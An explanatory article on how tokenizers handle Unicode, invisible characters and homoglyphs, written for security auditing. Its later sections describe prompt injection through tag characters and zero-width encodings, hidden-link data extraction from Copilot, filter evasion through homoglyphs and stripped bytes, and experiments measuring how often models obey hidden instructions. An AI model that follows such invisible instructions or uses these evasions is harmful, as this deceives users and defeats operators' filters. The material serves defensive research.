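# How tokenizer design creates hidden channels and blind spots in language models, and how to test and close them

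## From the screen to the model: characters, bytes and tokens

A tokenizer converts text into a sequence of whole numbers. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receives these numbers instead of the text, and the tokenizer converts the numbers the model produces back into text. This matters for security because the text on a screen can differ from the text in the file. Some characters are invisible on screen but still produce numbers for the model, so an attacker can use them to hide instructions in a document that looks normal to a human reader. Other characters are readable to a person but reach the model, or a filter in front of it, in a form that no longer matches the word they spell. To find these gaps, an auditor needs to know which forms text takes on its way into the model and what each conversion can add or lose.

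### Four forms of one text

On the screen, text is a row of glyphs, the images that a font supplies for characters. Each glyph represents at least one code point, the number that Unicode, the worldwide standard for encoding text, gives to a character. The current version of Unicode, 18.0, covers 172,808 characters, according to *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (2026) from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard. Code points are written as "U+" followed by a base-16 number, so capital A is U+0041.

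Files and networks carry text as bytes, which are groups of eight bits, and an encoding determines which bytes represent each code point. The most common encoding is UTF-8, which about 98.3% of websites used in July 2024, according to a figure cited in *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025). UTF-8 uses one byte for the letter A, two for the pound sign, three for the euro sign and four for 𝔸, the double-struck capital A used in mathematics.

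The last form is the list of token IDs. A token is a piece of text in the tokenizer's vocabulary, often a word or part of a word, and its ID is the number that represents it in the model. In UNC Charlotte's *TokenizationExamples* (2026), OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4 converts "soooo much rrrracing in Kannapolis this Summer!" into thirteen IDs, starting with 708 and ending with 0. The seven words and exclamation mark become thirteen tokens because the tokenizer builds unusual words from smaller pieces.

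The counts can differ widely from one form to the next. For example, the single emoji of two women kissing consists of eight code points: a woman, a heart, a kiss mark and a second woman, with three invisible joiners between them and an invisible selector that makes the heart display in colour. In UTF-8 it takes up 27 bytes. Di Cristofaro, a corpus linguist, ran a short sentence with an emoji and a word in look-alike letters through three programs that linguists use to count words. A person would count eight items, but one program counted nine and the other two counted thirteen. These programs are simpler than a language model's tokenizer, but they fail for a reason that applies to both: software works on code points rather than the glyphs a person sees.

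### Normalization

Characters become model input in up to four stages. The tokenizer may first normalize the text. It then splits the text into word-like chunks and segments each chunk into tokens. Finally, the model looks up a vector for each token.

Normalization exists because Unicode often allows more than one way to write the same thing. The letter é can be written as one code point, U+00E9, or as a plain e followed by U+0301, an accent that attaches to the letter before it. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines these two spellings as canonically equivalent, meaning that they stand for the same abstract character and should look and behave alike. A weaker relation, compatibility equivalence, links characters that share a meaning but may look different, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5, or the fraction ¼ and the sequence 1/4.

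All four normalization forms first break characters into their parts and put any accents into a fixed order. The forms with a C in their name then recombine the parts where possible, and the forms with a K (for "compatibility") also replace compatible variants.

| Form | Treatment of exact equivalents | Treatment of compatible variants | é becomes | The one-character ligature ﬁ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
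| NFD | takes them apart | keeps them | e + accent | ﬁ (unchanged) |
| NFC | takes them apart, then recombines | keeps them | é | ﬁ (unchanged) |
| NFKD | takes them apart | replaces them | e + accent | f + i |
| NFKC | takes them apart, then recombines | replaces them | é | f + i |

All four forms leave plain ASCII text (unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation) unchanged. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying the K forms blindly to arbitrary text because they erase distinctions that can carry meaning. NFKC, for example, turns an exponent into an ordinary digit. Such losses are the main drawback of normalizing a model's input.

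Joining two normalized strings can produce text that is not normalized. If one string ends in "a" and the next begins with a combining circumflex, each is correct NFC on its own, but the joined text should contain the single character â. Software that inserts a web page between a system message and a user's question therefore has to normalize the assembled prompt.

Tokenizers differ in which Unicode normalization form they apply, and some apply none. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the design choices that distinguish fourteen widely used tokenizers.

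### Splitting into words

Most tokenizers next split the text into chunks, roughly at the spaces, and no token can span two chunks. This step, called pre-tokenization, follows hand-written rules that limit which tokens can exist. For example, a tokenizer that splits at spaces cannot have "New York" as a single token, even though the phrase is very common in English. GPT-2's rules split "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while those of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, keep it whole. A space is usually grouped with the word after it, so the token with ID 318 in *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) is " is", including the leading space.

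Tokenizers split numbers inconsistently. GPT-4's rules cut digits into groups of up to three, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7, while some other tokenizers split every number into single digits. Where no rule applies, the split depends on the statistics of the training text. In *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, for example, 127 is one token, but 677 and 804 are two tokens each.

### Segmentation into tokens

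The tokenizer then divides each chunk into entries of its vocabulary. The most common way to build that vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a data compression method. BPE starts from single characters, counts all neighbouring pairs in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new entry, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

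Suppose the training text consists of "cafe" four times, "cape" three times and "safe" twice. The pair c-a occurs seven times, more than any other, so it merges first.

| Merge | Pair and its count | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | none | c·a·f·e, c·a·p·e, s·a·f·e |
| 1 | c + a, 7 times | ca·f·e, ca·p·e, s·a·f·e |
| 2 | f + e, 6 times | ca·fe, ca·p·e, s·a·fe |
| 3 | ca + fe, 4 times | cafe, ca·p·e, s·a·fe |

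To encode new text, the tokenizer replays the merges in the order it learned them. This turns "cafe" into a single token, while "face", which has the same four letters, stays in four pieces because it contains none of the merged pairs. If an invisible character is inserted between the a and the f of "cafe", "ca" and "fe" still form, but the third merge cannot happen because they are no longer adjacent. The model then receives two fragments with the invisible character between them instead of one familiar word.

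Real vocabularies are built the same way on a much larger scale. Frequent strings become single tokens and rare ones are split into several, so the vocabulary reflects the text the tokenizer was trained on. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer trained on raw web pages may well have a token for the typo "teh", while one trained on edited prose probably will not.

WordPiece, used in Google's BERT models, also merges pairs, but at each step it picks the merge that most increases the likelihood of the training text. Unigram instead starts with a very large set of candidate pieces and repeatedly discards those whose removal least worsens a simple statistical model of the text. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that BPE and WordPiece give one fixed result for a given text, while Unigram assigns probabilities to its pieces and so allows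 several valid segmentations of the same word.

Pure byte models have no learned vocabulary. Google's ByT5 treats every UTF-8 byte as a token and needs only 259 entries, while the largest vocabularies in the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues have more than 256,000. However, byte models need more tokens for the same text. A budget of 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer and about 471 gigabytes with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2.

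### Characters outside the vocabulary

A vocabulary built from a sample of text will lack some Unicode characters. Older tokenizers replace whatever they cannot represent with a single placeholder, called the unknown token. The tokenizer of T5, a Google model from 2020, cannot represent curly braces, so the model receives code without the braces that mark its structure. This makes T5 a poor fit for many programming languages.

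Newer designs mostly use byte fallback. They add all 256 bytes to the vocabulary, so that any character without its own entry is encoded as the two, three or four bytes of its UTF-8 form. Some BPE tokenizers, including GPT-2's, achieve the same effect by starting their merges from bytes.

The choice between an unknown token and byte fallback is a security tradeoff. An unknown token replaces every character missing from the vocabulary with the same placeholder, which erases a message spelled out in rare invisible characters but also erases legitimate characters. Byte fallback preserves everything, so a name in a rare script reaches the model intact, but so does an invisible message, unless an earlier step removes it.

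### Looking up the vectors

Each ID selects one row of the model's embedding table. The row is a vector, a list of numbers learned during training, and from this point on the model computes only with vectors. The vector for "cafe" doesn't list the letters c, a, f and e, so the model learns what it can about spelling indirectly, from the contexts in which the token occurs. Altıntaş and colleagues illustrate the consequence with "dogs". The model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" if the tokenizer splits the word into "dog" and "s", but it has to learn a separate vector if "dogs" is a single token.

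The table also has rows for reserved tokens, which mark structure such as the start of a user's turn. Only the serving software should write these tokens.

### Characters that show nothing, and characters that look alike

Unicode classifies many of the characters that leave no mark on the screen as default ignorable. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* recommends that software that does not support such a character draw nothing and give it no width. Spaces and tabs are a separate class because they leave a visible gap. Each family of invisible characters has legitimate uses, most of which the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes.

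| Family | Examples | Honest use |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | U+200B | marks possible line breaks in scripts without spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer |
| Joiner and non-joiner | U+200D, U+200C | control how letters connect in Persian and in Indic scripts; the joiner also builds compound emoji |
| Word joiner | U+2060 | forbids a line break at its position |
| Byte order mark | U+FEFF | signals the encoding at the start of a file |
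| Soft hyphen | U+00AD | marks where a word may divide at the end of a line |
| Direction controls | U+200E, U+202E | keep mixed text in order, for example Hebrew with English names |
| Variation selectors | U+FE0E, U+FE0F | choose a form of the preceding character, such as plain or colour emoji, or a variant of a Chinese character |
| Tag characters | U+E0020 to U+E007F | spell out codes inside certain emoji, the flag of Scotland among them |

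Tag characters deserve particular attention in an audit. The Unicode Consortium introduced them to label the language of plain text, a use it has since deprecated. They correspond one by one to the ASCII characters, so they amount to a second, invisible English alphabet. Variation selectors present a related problem. Only listed pairs of character and selector are valid, but under the Consortium's *Variation Sequences*, a selector in an invalid pair stays invisible and the character before it looks unchanged.

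That rule keeps outdated software from cluttering text with empty boxes, but it also lets anyone store information in text invisibly. In 2026 the Unicode Consortium began to narrow it. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed that software use the missing-glyph symbol to show "misplaced" invisible characters, such as a variation selector after a line break or a tag character outside a valid emoji. Attackers can use these characters to conceal text from users and inject prompts. Version 18.0 of the standard, released that September, recommends making improper variation selectors visible, and the Consortium gave attacks on AI applications as a reason. This helps people who look at the text, but the recommendation covers only display, so a tokenizer that receives the same file still passes the selectors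 on.

Homoglyphs are visible characters that look the same, or nearly the same, but have different code points. In most fonts, readers can't tell Latin "a" (U+0061) from Cyrillic "а" (U+0430). Unicode cannot merge them because Russian needs its own letter, just as mathematicians need 𝔸 to differ from A. The danger comes from mixing scripts, since one Cyrillic letter inside an English word defeats a filter that searches for the Latin spelling.

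The normalization forms solve little of this. NFKC turns 𝔸 into A because the two are compatibility equivalents. But Cyrillic and Latin "a" are neither canonical nor compatibility equivalents, so all four forms keep them distinct. All four also keep zero-width spaces.

### One word, three spellings

The word "café" illustrates the path from screen to model. The table lists it in composed form, in decomposed form, and in composed form with a zero-width space after the "a". All three appear on screen as the same four letters.

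| Spelling | Code points | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Composed | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 (4) | 63 61 66 C3 A9 (5) |
| Decomposed | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 (5) | 63 61 66 65 CC 81 (6) |
| Composed, with zero-width space | U+0063 U+0061 U+200B U+0066 U+00E9 (5) | 63 61 E2 80 8B 66 C3 A9 (8) |

The zero-width space adds one code point and three bytes to either spelling, so the decomposed word with one inserted has six code points and nine bytes. Any two of these strings differ when compared byte by byte, and a blocklist that contains only the composed spelling will miss the others. NFC makes the composed and decomposed spellings identical but doesn't remove the zero-width space.

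In a pure byte model such as ByT5, the text takes five, six or eight tokens, one for each byte. With BPE, the number depends on the merges the tokenizer has learned. Any tokenizer that can restore its input exactly must produce a different token sequence for each of the three spellings, since otherwise decoding could not recover the original spelling. Only tests on the model can show whether the difference changes its answer.

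### Hidden channels and blind spots

A hidden channel is a way for information to enter or leave a model without a human reader seeing it. Tag characters in a web page are a hidden channel into the model if the tokenizer passes them on and the model can interpret them. Invisible characters in a model's answer are also a hidden channel if a receiving program can decode them.

A blind spot is visible text that the model, or a filter in front of it, fails to represent properly. T5's missing curly braces are a blind spot in the model itself. A word filter that misses a word spelled with a Cyrillic "а" also has a blind spot. The model behind that filter may well understand the word, as the attacker hopes.

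Both problems persist partly because developers have to fix the vocabulary before training starts, since the embedding table needs a row for every entry. They could in principle learn the segmentation and the model together, but Alqahtani and colleagues caution that this risks unstable training. Developers therefore train the tokenizer first, on its own sample of text, or, as often happens, reuse one from another group or an earlier model. Meta used GPT-2's tokenizer for its OPT models, and the research group EleutherAI reused the tokenizer of its GPT-NeoX-20B for its Pythia models. Reuse saves work and keeps systems compatible, but it also brings in a vocabulary that fits other data or other languages. A string that was frequent in the tokenizer's sample but is rare in the model's training text still gets a row in the table, but training hardly changes its vector, which leaves the token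 under-trained. A script that barely appeared in the sample gets few entries or none, even if many of the model's users write in it.

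## Checking how a tokenizer encodes rare and invisible characters

The first audit needs the tokenizer but not the model. It finds out which invisible characters survive the conversion into token IDs, since only those can carry a hidden message to the model. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the code points to test.
2. Encode each one alone and record its token IDs.
3. Encode it again inside a word and at the end of a word, and compare the IDs with those of the same word without it.
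4. Decode the IDs and compare the result with the original, code point by code point.
5. Sort the characters by what the tokenizer did to them.

### Choosing the characters

Unicode lists the default ignorable characters in DerivedCoreProperties.txt, under the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point. The Unicode Consortium (2026) tells developers to use this list as it stands, because rebuilding it from other properties can introduce errors. For example, Unicode reclassified the zero-width space from a space to a format character, so a script that looks only for spaces now misses it.

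The list covers almost all format characters, all variation selectors and a few special cases such as Hangul fillers, which are blank placeholders in Korean script. It also includes three ranges, totaling 4,121 code points, that the Unicode Consortium reserves for future invisible characters. Most of these code points are still unassigned, and before version 18.0 the advice to show nothing applied to them too. An audit limited to assigned characters would skip most of the code points that can be invisible on screen.

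Control characters, private-use characters and a few format characters are not on the list. The Consortium leaves them off because it wants software to show a visible sign when it cannot interpret them. Some programs may not, so the auditor should test these characters too.

In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) looked for characters that could invisibly mark documents, so that an author could later find out whether someone had trained a model on them. They displayed each of the 235 code points in Unicode's control and format categories in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and kept the 130 that had no visible effect. Their list is based on what people see, which the Unicode list alone cannot show, but it omits all 256 variation selectors because Unicode classes them as marks rather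 than format characters. A thorough audit combines the two lists.

### Encoding in context

A character can produce different tokens alone and next to a letter. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is a general property of tokenizers. If a program tokenizes two strings separately and joins the results, there is always a token boundary at the join. If it joins the strings first, a single token may span that point. In mathematical terms, tokenizing is not a homomorphism, a conversion f for which f(xy) always equals f(x) followed by f(y). Turning tokens back into bytes is a homomorphism, because the bytes are the same however the program groups the tokens.

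The character's position also affects the token count. Inside a word such as "cafe", the extra tokens include fragments of the split word as well as the character itself. Li and colleagues avoided most of this splitting by placing each character between the letter "A" and the following space. Testing both positions separates the tokens that encode the character from those added by splitting the word.

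### Sorting the results

| Result | Sign in the audit | Effect on a hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | The IDs are the same as without the character | The model receives nothing |
| Replaced by an unknown token | Different characters produce the same placeholder ID | The model receives the number and position of the characters, but not their identity |
| One token of its own | One extra ID, specific to the character | The message arrives whole |
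| Merged with a neighbour | No extra ID, but the neighbour's ID changes | The message arrives whole, and a check that only counts tokens misses it |
| Split into bytes | Usually two to four extra IDs, which together restore the character | The message arrives whole but uses more tokens |

The auditor should look at the IDs before the decoded text, because many decoding functions can leave out special tokens. When they do, an unknown token can disappear from the output, as if the tokenizer had dropped the character. Some tokenizers also replace a character during normalization, for instance with an ordinary space. This closes the channel for the original character but makes the comparison in step 4 fail.

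### Token counts for invisible characters

Li and colleagues ran their 130 characters through ten tokenizers. The table shows how many characters added zero, one, two, three, or four tokens.

| Tokenizer | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, OPT and GPT-Neo (identical results) | 0 | 2 | 21 | 12 | 95 |
| t5-small | 6 | 124 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| flan-t5-small | 6 | 124 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
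| Mistral-7B | 0 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 105 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 9 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 106 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 11 | 13 | 42 | 64 |

Only t5-small ignored any characters, and it ignored six. In the eight tokenizers outside the T5 family, every character added at least one token, and most added three or four.

The researchers compared these results with the 1,376 characters that Unicode classifies as emoji. Pooled over the tokenizers, about 22% of the invisible characters and 21% of the emoji added exactly one token. Li and colleagues conclude that tokenizers handle emoji no more efficiently than invisible characters, even though emoji are common and meaningful. But the pooled figure depends heavily on the two T5 tokenizers, which produced 248 of the 286 one-token results for invisible characters. Without them, the share falls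 from 286 of 1,300 results to 38 of 1,040, or less than 4%. If the T5 tokenizers also added one token for every emoji, they would account for 20 of the 21 percentage points for emoji. Emoji took two or three tokens more often than invisible characters did, and four tokens less often.

Li and colleagues report only the number of tokens, which isn't enough to tell whether a hidden message would reach T5. T5 has an unknown token, so the 124 characters that add one token might each have their own vocabulary entry, or they might all become the unknown token. A message written in these characters would reach the model in the first case but be unreadable in the second.

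The six characters that added no tokens in flan-t5-small raise a similar doubt. Because each produced at least one token when encoded alone, Li and colleagues infer that the tokenizer merged them with the "A". But a tokenizer that turned them into spaces could give the same counts. Decoding the token IDs would settle both questions.

### Token counts for variation selectors

The 256 variation selectors fill the gap in that study. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of selectors that take one, two, three or four tokens in six tokenizers. The table converts these percentages to counts.

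| Tokenizer | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1 | 15 | 4 | 236 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B and Vicuna-13B | 1 | 0 | 15 | 240 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2 | 0 | 14 | 240 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 16 | 7 | 233 | 0 |

Token counts largely follow the length of each character in UTF-8. The 16 original variation selectors take three bytes each, and the 240 that Unicode added later take four. Llama 2 uses one token per byte for all but one of them. The exception is probably U+FE0F, the selector for colour emoji, which is common in ordinary text.

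GPT-4's tokenizer encodes the selector U+E0121 as the IDs 175, 254, 226 and 94, which stand for its four bytes, F3 A0 84 A1. The same tokenizer used at most three tokens for each of the invisible characters that Li and colleagues tested. An auditor therefore has to test each family of characters, because a result for one does not carry over to another.

The figures for Llama 3.1 are probably too low. Gao and colleagues list the IDs 254, 226 and 95 for the same selector. Each ID stands for a single byte rather than a merged pair, so the three cannot cover the selector's four bytes. The first byte appears to be missing, because Llama 3 took its vocabulary from OpenAI's, in which 254 stands for the second byte of the selector. The last ID also seems to belong to the next selector, U+E0122. Decoding the list would have revealed the error, because these three bytes do not form a character.

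Gao and colleagues also found that variation selectors can undermine the safety training of openly available models, so auditors should not treat them as harmless formatting.

### Why bytes let everything through

Most of these tokenizers can encode any character byte by byte, so they never have to stop with an error, drop the text or replace it, which are the three options Firestone and colleagues list for text outside the vocabulary.

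This design has two versions. In byte-level tokenizers, a token can be any sequence of bytes, including part of a character or the end of one character and the start of the next. Firestone and colleagues place OpenAI's models since GPT-2 in this group, along with Qwen, Llama 3 and OLMo. Byte-fallback tokenizers build their ordinary tokens from whole characters and keep a separate set of single-byte tokens for everything else. Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma work this way.

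Gemma 3's tokenizer falls back to bytes when its vocabulary has no entry for a character. For example, the Old Church Slavonic word for "many-eyed" can contain the multiocular o, a letter that appears in a single 15th-century manuscript. The tokenizer encodes this letter as three byte tokens, EA, 99 and AE, so the model receives the complete word. The tokenizer encodes invisible characters the same way, so canonicalization has to remove them before the text is split into tokens.

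### Output that is not valid text

A vocabulary with byte tokens also lets a model produce bytes that do not form valid text. In UTF-8, the first byte of a character determines how many bytes follow, and the following bytes must fall within certain ranges. For example, the symbol ∀ is encoded as the bytes E2 88 80, and neither 80 nor E2 88 is valid on its own. Thirteen byte values never appear in valid UTF-8.

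Firestone and colleagues prove that a model can produce invalid output whenever its vocabulary contains even one token that is not valid UTF-8 on its own. A tokenizer's possible outputs include every sequence of its tokens, including the invalid token by itself. Training can make such output very unlikely but not impossible. The proof also covers byte-fallback tokenizers, because a single byte token such as 0x80 is invalid on its own.

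The second part of their argument is that the order of operations matters. Suppose a model produces ∀ as two tokens, E2 88 and then 80. If a program joins the tokens and then reads the bytes as text, it gets ∀. If it reads each token as text first, both are invalid, and it usually replaces each with the replacement character U+FFFD (�). Joining the results can't recover ∀ because the original bytes are gone. Reading bytes as text is therefore not a homomorphism, and software that treats it as one will damage some output.

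This happened in programs that stream a language model's answer to the user. In 2023 a user of Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference reported missing and garbled characters in streamed text. vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang had the same fault, and all four programs adopted similar fixes. The software keeps the full list of token IDs. When a new token arrives, it decodes the most recent tokens with and without the new one. If the new token makes the text longer and the text does not end in a replacement character, the software sends the added part. Otherwise it waits for the next token.

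The fix works when tokens arrive one after another and eventually complete each character, but not when two programs decode separate parts of an answer and then join the text. Firestone and colleagues demonstrate this with the opening words of the *Rigveda*, an ancient Sanskrit text. GPT-4's tokenizer encodes these words as twelve tokens. If one program decodes the first five and another decodes the remaining seven, the joined text is wrong because the cut falls inside a character. A Serbian phrase in Cyrillic, encoded with Qwen3's tokenizer, was still correct after joining because none of its characters were split between tokens. Software can therefore pass a streaming test in English or Serbian and still garble Sanskrit.

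Synchromesh and SynCode are tools that force a model's output to follow a grammar, such as that of a programming language. Both checked the output character by character and failed when a token held only part of a character. Firestone and colleagues tested SynCode on 100 tweets, with the model having to answer each one with one of three emoji. The old version crashed on every tweet. After they rewrote it to check bytes instead, it never crashed, and the model chose the correct emoji 62% of the time.

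Software that encounters invalid bytes should replace them or stop with an error. The Unicode standard strongly discourages dropping them silently, because this joins the text on either side and can change its meaning. For example, a filter might allow two harmless fragments separated by invalid bytes, and the next program might then remove those bytes, joining the fragments into a complete command. The risk is greatest when a program executes code that a model has written.

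The auditor can test for both problems with a text that contains emoji and several scripts. They split the text's token list at every position, pass the pieces through the serving software in order, and compare the streamed result with the original. They also add a stray byte token and check that a replacement character appears in the output. Logs should keep the token IDs as well as the text, since different invalid bytes can produce the same replacement character.

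### What a successful round trip leaves open

If the decoded text matches the input, the tokenizer has preserved every code point, but the match doesn't show what a person will see. A soft hyphen is invisible in the middle of a line but appears as a hyphen when the word breaks there. An invisible character between a letter and its combining accent can make a dotted circle appear. Li and colleagues caution that their 130 characters may not be invisible everywhere, since some affect the layout or leave a gap in certain browsers and editors.

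Repeating a character can also change whether it is visible. In the proposal by Freytag and colleagues for version 18.0, one variation selector after a letter still shows nothing, but a second one immediately after it counts as misplaced and should appear as a missing glyph. Most ignorable characters should also appear as a missing glyph when they occur twice in a row, and unassigned ones should do so wherever they occur. A display test should therefore include both single characters and runs, and should be done in the program that the human reviewers use.

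Characters can also be lost before they reach the tokenizer. Li and colleagues placed their 130 characters in a PDF and recovered 20 with one font and two with another. Copying the text from the PDF preserved all 20 in the viewer Evince and none in Firefox. All 130 survived on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, although some page sources contained them as written-out codes. An attacker who plants text on a web page therefore has far more characters to choose from than one who uses a PDF.

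Chatbots also differed when Li and colleagues asked three of them to repeat a text with an invisible character between two letters. DeepSeek returned all 130 characters. Mistral's Le Chat did so for typed text, but gave written-out codes when the text came in a file. ChatGPT returned only 32 for typed text and 33 for a file, although both OpenAI tokenizers in the study encoded every character. Li and colleagues attribute this to filtering. But a model that received the characters and failed to copy them would give the same result, so a failed repetition does not prove that the channel is closed.

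A character can have its own token without the model having learned what the character means, because the token may be under-trained. Tokens that hold only part of a character can also be under-trained. Finding under-trained tokens takes a separate test.

A model can still learn information carried by characters that its tokenizer splits into bytes. Li and colleagues inserted fixed sequences of invisible characters into documents and fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on collections that included them. When given the first part of a sequence, the models often produced the rest. This test detected the use of marked documents in 96.7% of cases with no false positives, even though Mistral's tokenizer splits most of these characters into four tokens. The models had seen the sequences many times during fine-tuning, so the result does not show whether a model without this training would understand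 such characters or follow instructions written in them.

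## Testing whether a model follows text that people cannot see

An invisible character that survives tokenization can carry a message, but an attack works only if the model reads the message and acts on it. Early research used invisible characters more simply, to make language software fail. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) traces this work to *Bad Characters* (Boucher et al., 2022), which catalogued attacks based on invisible characters, homoglyphs, reordering and deletion.

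In January 2024 Riley Goodside showed that invisible characters could also carry instructions. Goodside posted a simple text with a hidden request in tag characters, the invisible copy of the ASCII alphabet, and ChatGPT responded by calling the image generator DALL-E. A few days later the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a program that converts ordinary text into tag characters and back, which he described in *ASCII Smuggler Tool* on his blog, Embrace The Red. The technique became known as ASCII smuggling. Rehberger suspected that models could read tag characters because their training data contained some. He pointed out that human review offers little protection, since a person who copies, forwards or approves a text passes on the hidden part too.

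Rehberger later used tag characters against Microsoft's Copilot assistant to extract personal information through hidden links. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by late August 2024, according to a news report cited in Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*.

### The Reverse CAPTCHA experiment

These demonstrations showed that the attack could work, but not how often. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured the rate with 30 trivia questions. Each came with an invisible instruction to give a specific wrong answer, so the reply usually showed whether the model had followed the visible question or the hidden instruction.

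Graves hid the instructions in two ways. The first, zero-width binary, uses two zero-width characters as 0 and 1, with eight of them for each letter. Rehberger described a similar scheme in 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*. Graves's second method uses one invisible tag character per letter, so a twelve-character instruction takes twelve invisible characters instead of 96.

Each encoding came with four levels of help:

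| Level | What the system prompt reveals | What the hidden text requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unhinted | Nothing | Reply with a certain word |
| Code points | Which invisible characters are present, and that they encode an instruction | The same |
| Full hint | The complete decoding rules | The same |
| Full hint with injection | The complete decoding rules | Ignore all earlier instructions and give the word as the answer |

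Including a control with no hidden text, each question had nine versions, which made 270 cases in total. Graves ran them on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running Python code. Most combinations of model, tool setting and version had 90 outputs, three for each question, and the whole experiment produced 8,308 outputs.

Graves defines compliance as the share of hidden-text cases in which the reply contains the hidden answer and not the visible one. The first two columns of figures below combine both encodings, and the last two combine the runs with and without tools. All four columns average over the hint levels.

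| Model | Without tools | With tools | Zero-width binary | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Every model followed the hidden text more often when it had tools. A model without tools has to work out the hidden letters from their tokens, while one with Python can write a short program to convert them. Graves found such programs in most of the replies where a model with tools followed the hidden text.

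Tools had little effect, however, when the system prompt contained no hints. Compliance was then at most 1.1% without tools and between 0% and 11% with them. The 71.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore an average of very different conditions. If every condition had the same number of outputs, Sonnet must have followed between 91% and 95% of the hidden instructions when it had both tools and hints.

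### Exposure and ability

The figure measured without hints better estimates ordinary exposure, because someone who plants text in a web page or an email usually can't edit the system prompt of the assistant that reads it. The model therefore gets the invisible characters without an explanation. Graves calls someone in this position a passive attacker.

The hinted figures measure whether a model can decode the text when told how. They also apply to what Graves calls an active attacker, who controls part of the prompt, such as a tool description that the assistant loads. But the hints in this experiment came from the system prompt, which models are trained to follow, so a model that decodes the message may be acting on the operator's apparent intent. A high hinted rate therefore doesn't show that the model would follow the same message in a stranger's document.

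The fourth hint level was meant to test whether openly hostile wording changes how often a model complies. Graves reports that hostile wording lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% in Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% in GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% in Claude Sonnet 4. The increase for Sonnet is probably an artefact, because the hostile wording always came with full hints, while the figure for harmless wording appears to average the other three levels, including the one without hints. Without the unhinted runs, Sonnet's compliance with harmless wording would be at least 62%, slightly above its compliance with hostile wording. A fair comparison would use full hints for both wordings.

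### Why the encodings gave different results

With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width binary but almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all of those in tag characters and 48% to 68% of those in binary. Graves suggests that tokenizers explain the difference, but didn't inspect them. OpenAI's might give each zero-width character its own token but merge tag characters, while Anthropic's might do the reverse.

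There is reason to doubt this, because merging characters into one token doesn't erase them, and a model can still read characters that are split into several tokens, as the fine-tuned Mistral-7B did.

A filter at OpenAI could also explain the result. If the company removes tag characters but not zero-width characters before the text reaches the model, no hint or Python tool could recover the tag characters. This would fit Li and colleagues' test, in which ChatGPT repeated only 32 or 33 of 130 invisible characters. Unicode has 97 assigned tag characters, so if all of them were among the 130, removing them would leave 33. But that test used the chat product, while Graves used the programming interface (API), and OpenAI may filter the two differently.

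A researcher could separate these causes by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The researcher could encode the hidden instructions with the model's own tokenizer, check that the token IDs preserve every character, and feed the IDs directly to the model, which would rule out a provider's filter. The researcher could then ask the model to write out the hidden text before testing whether it follows the text unprompted. This would distinguish a model that cannot read the text from one that can read it but does not follow it.

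The next step would be to compare models. If two models with the same tokenizer give very different results, the difference comes from their training. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, the researcher would have to train small models with different tokenizers on the same data, including the same training in reading invisible text. If the hypothesis is right, their compliance would still differ by encoding.

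### Results from later in 2026

Aiersilan and colleagues used the same channel in a program that lets teachers hide an instruction in an assignment, so that a chatbot's answer reveals that a student pasted in the whole text. The instruction, written in tag characters, is to open with a reminder about academic honesty and end with a code word. The model gets no hint that the hidden text is there.

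Their tests from July and August 2026 include newer models:

| Model | Tested through | Response to the hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | API | Followed it in 6 of 6 trials |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | API | Followed it in 6 of 6 trials |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | API | Followed it in 6 of 6 trials |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Chat product | Showed no sign of it |
| Claude Opus 5 | Chat product | Did not follow it, and warned the user |

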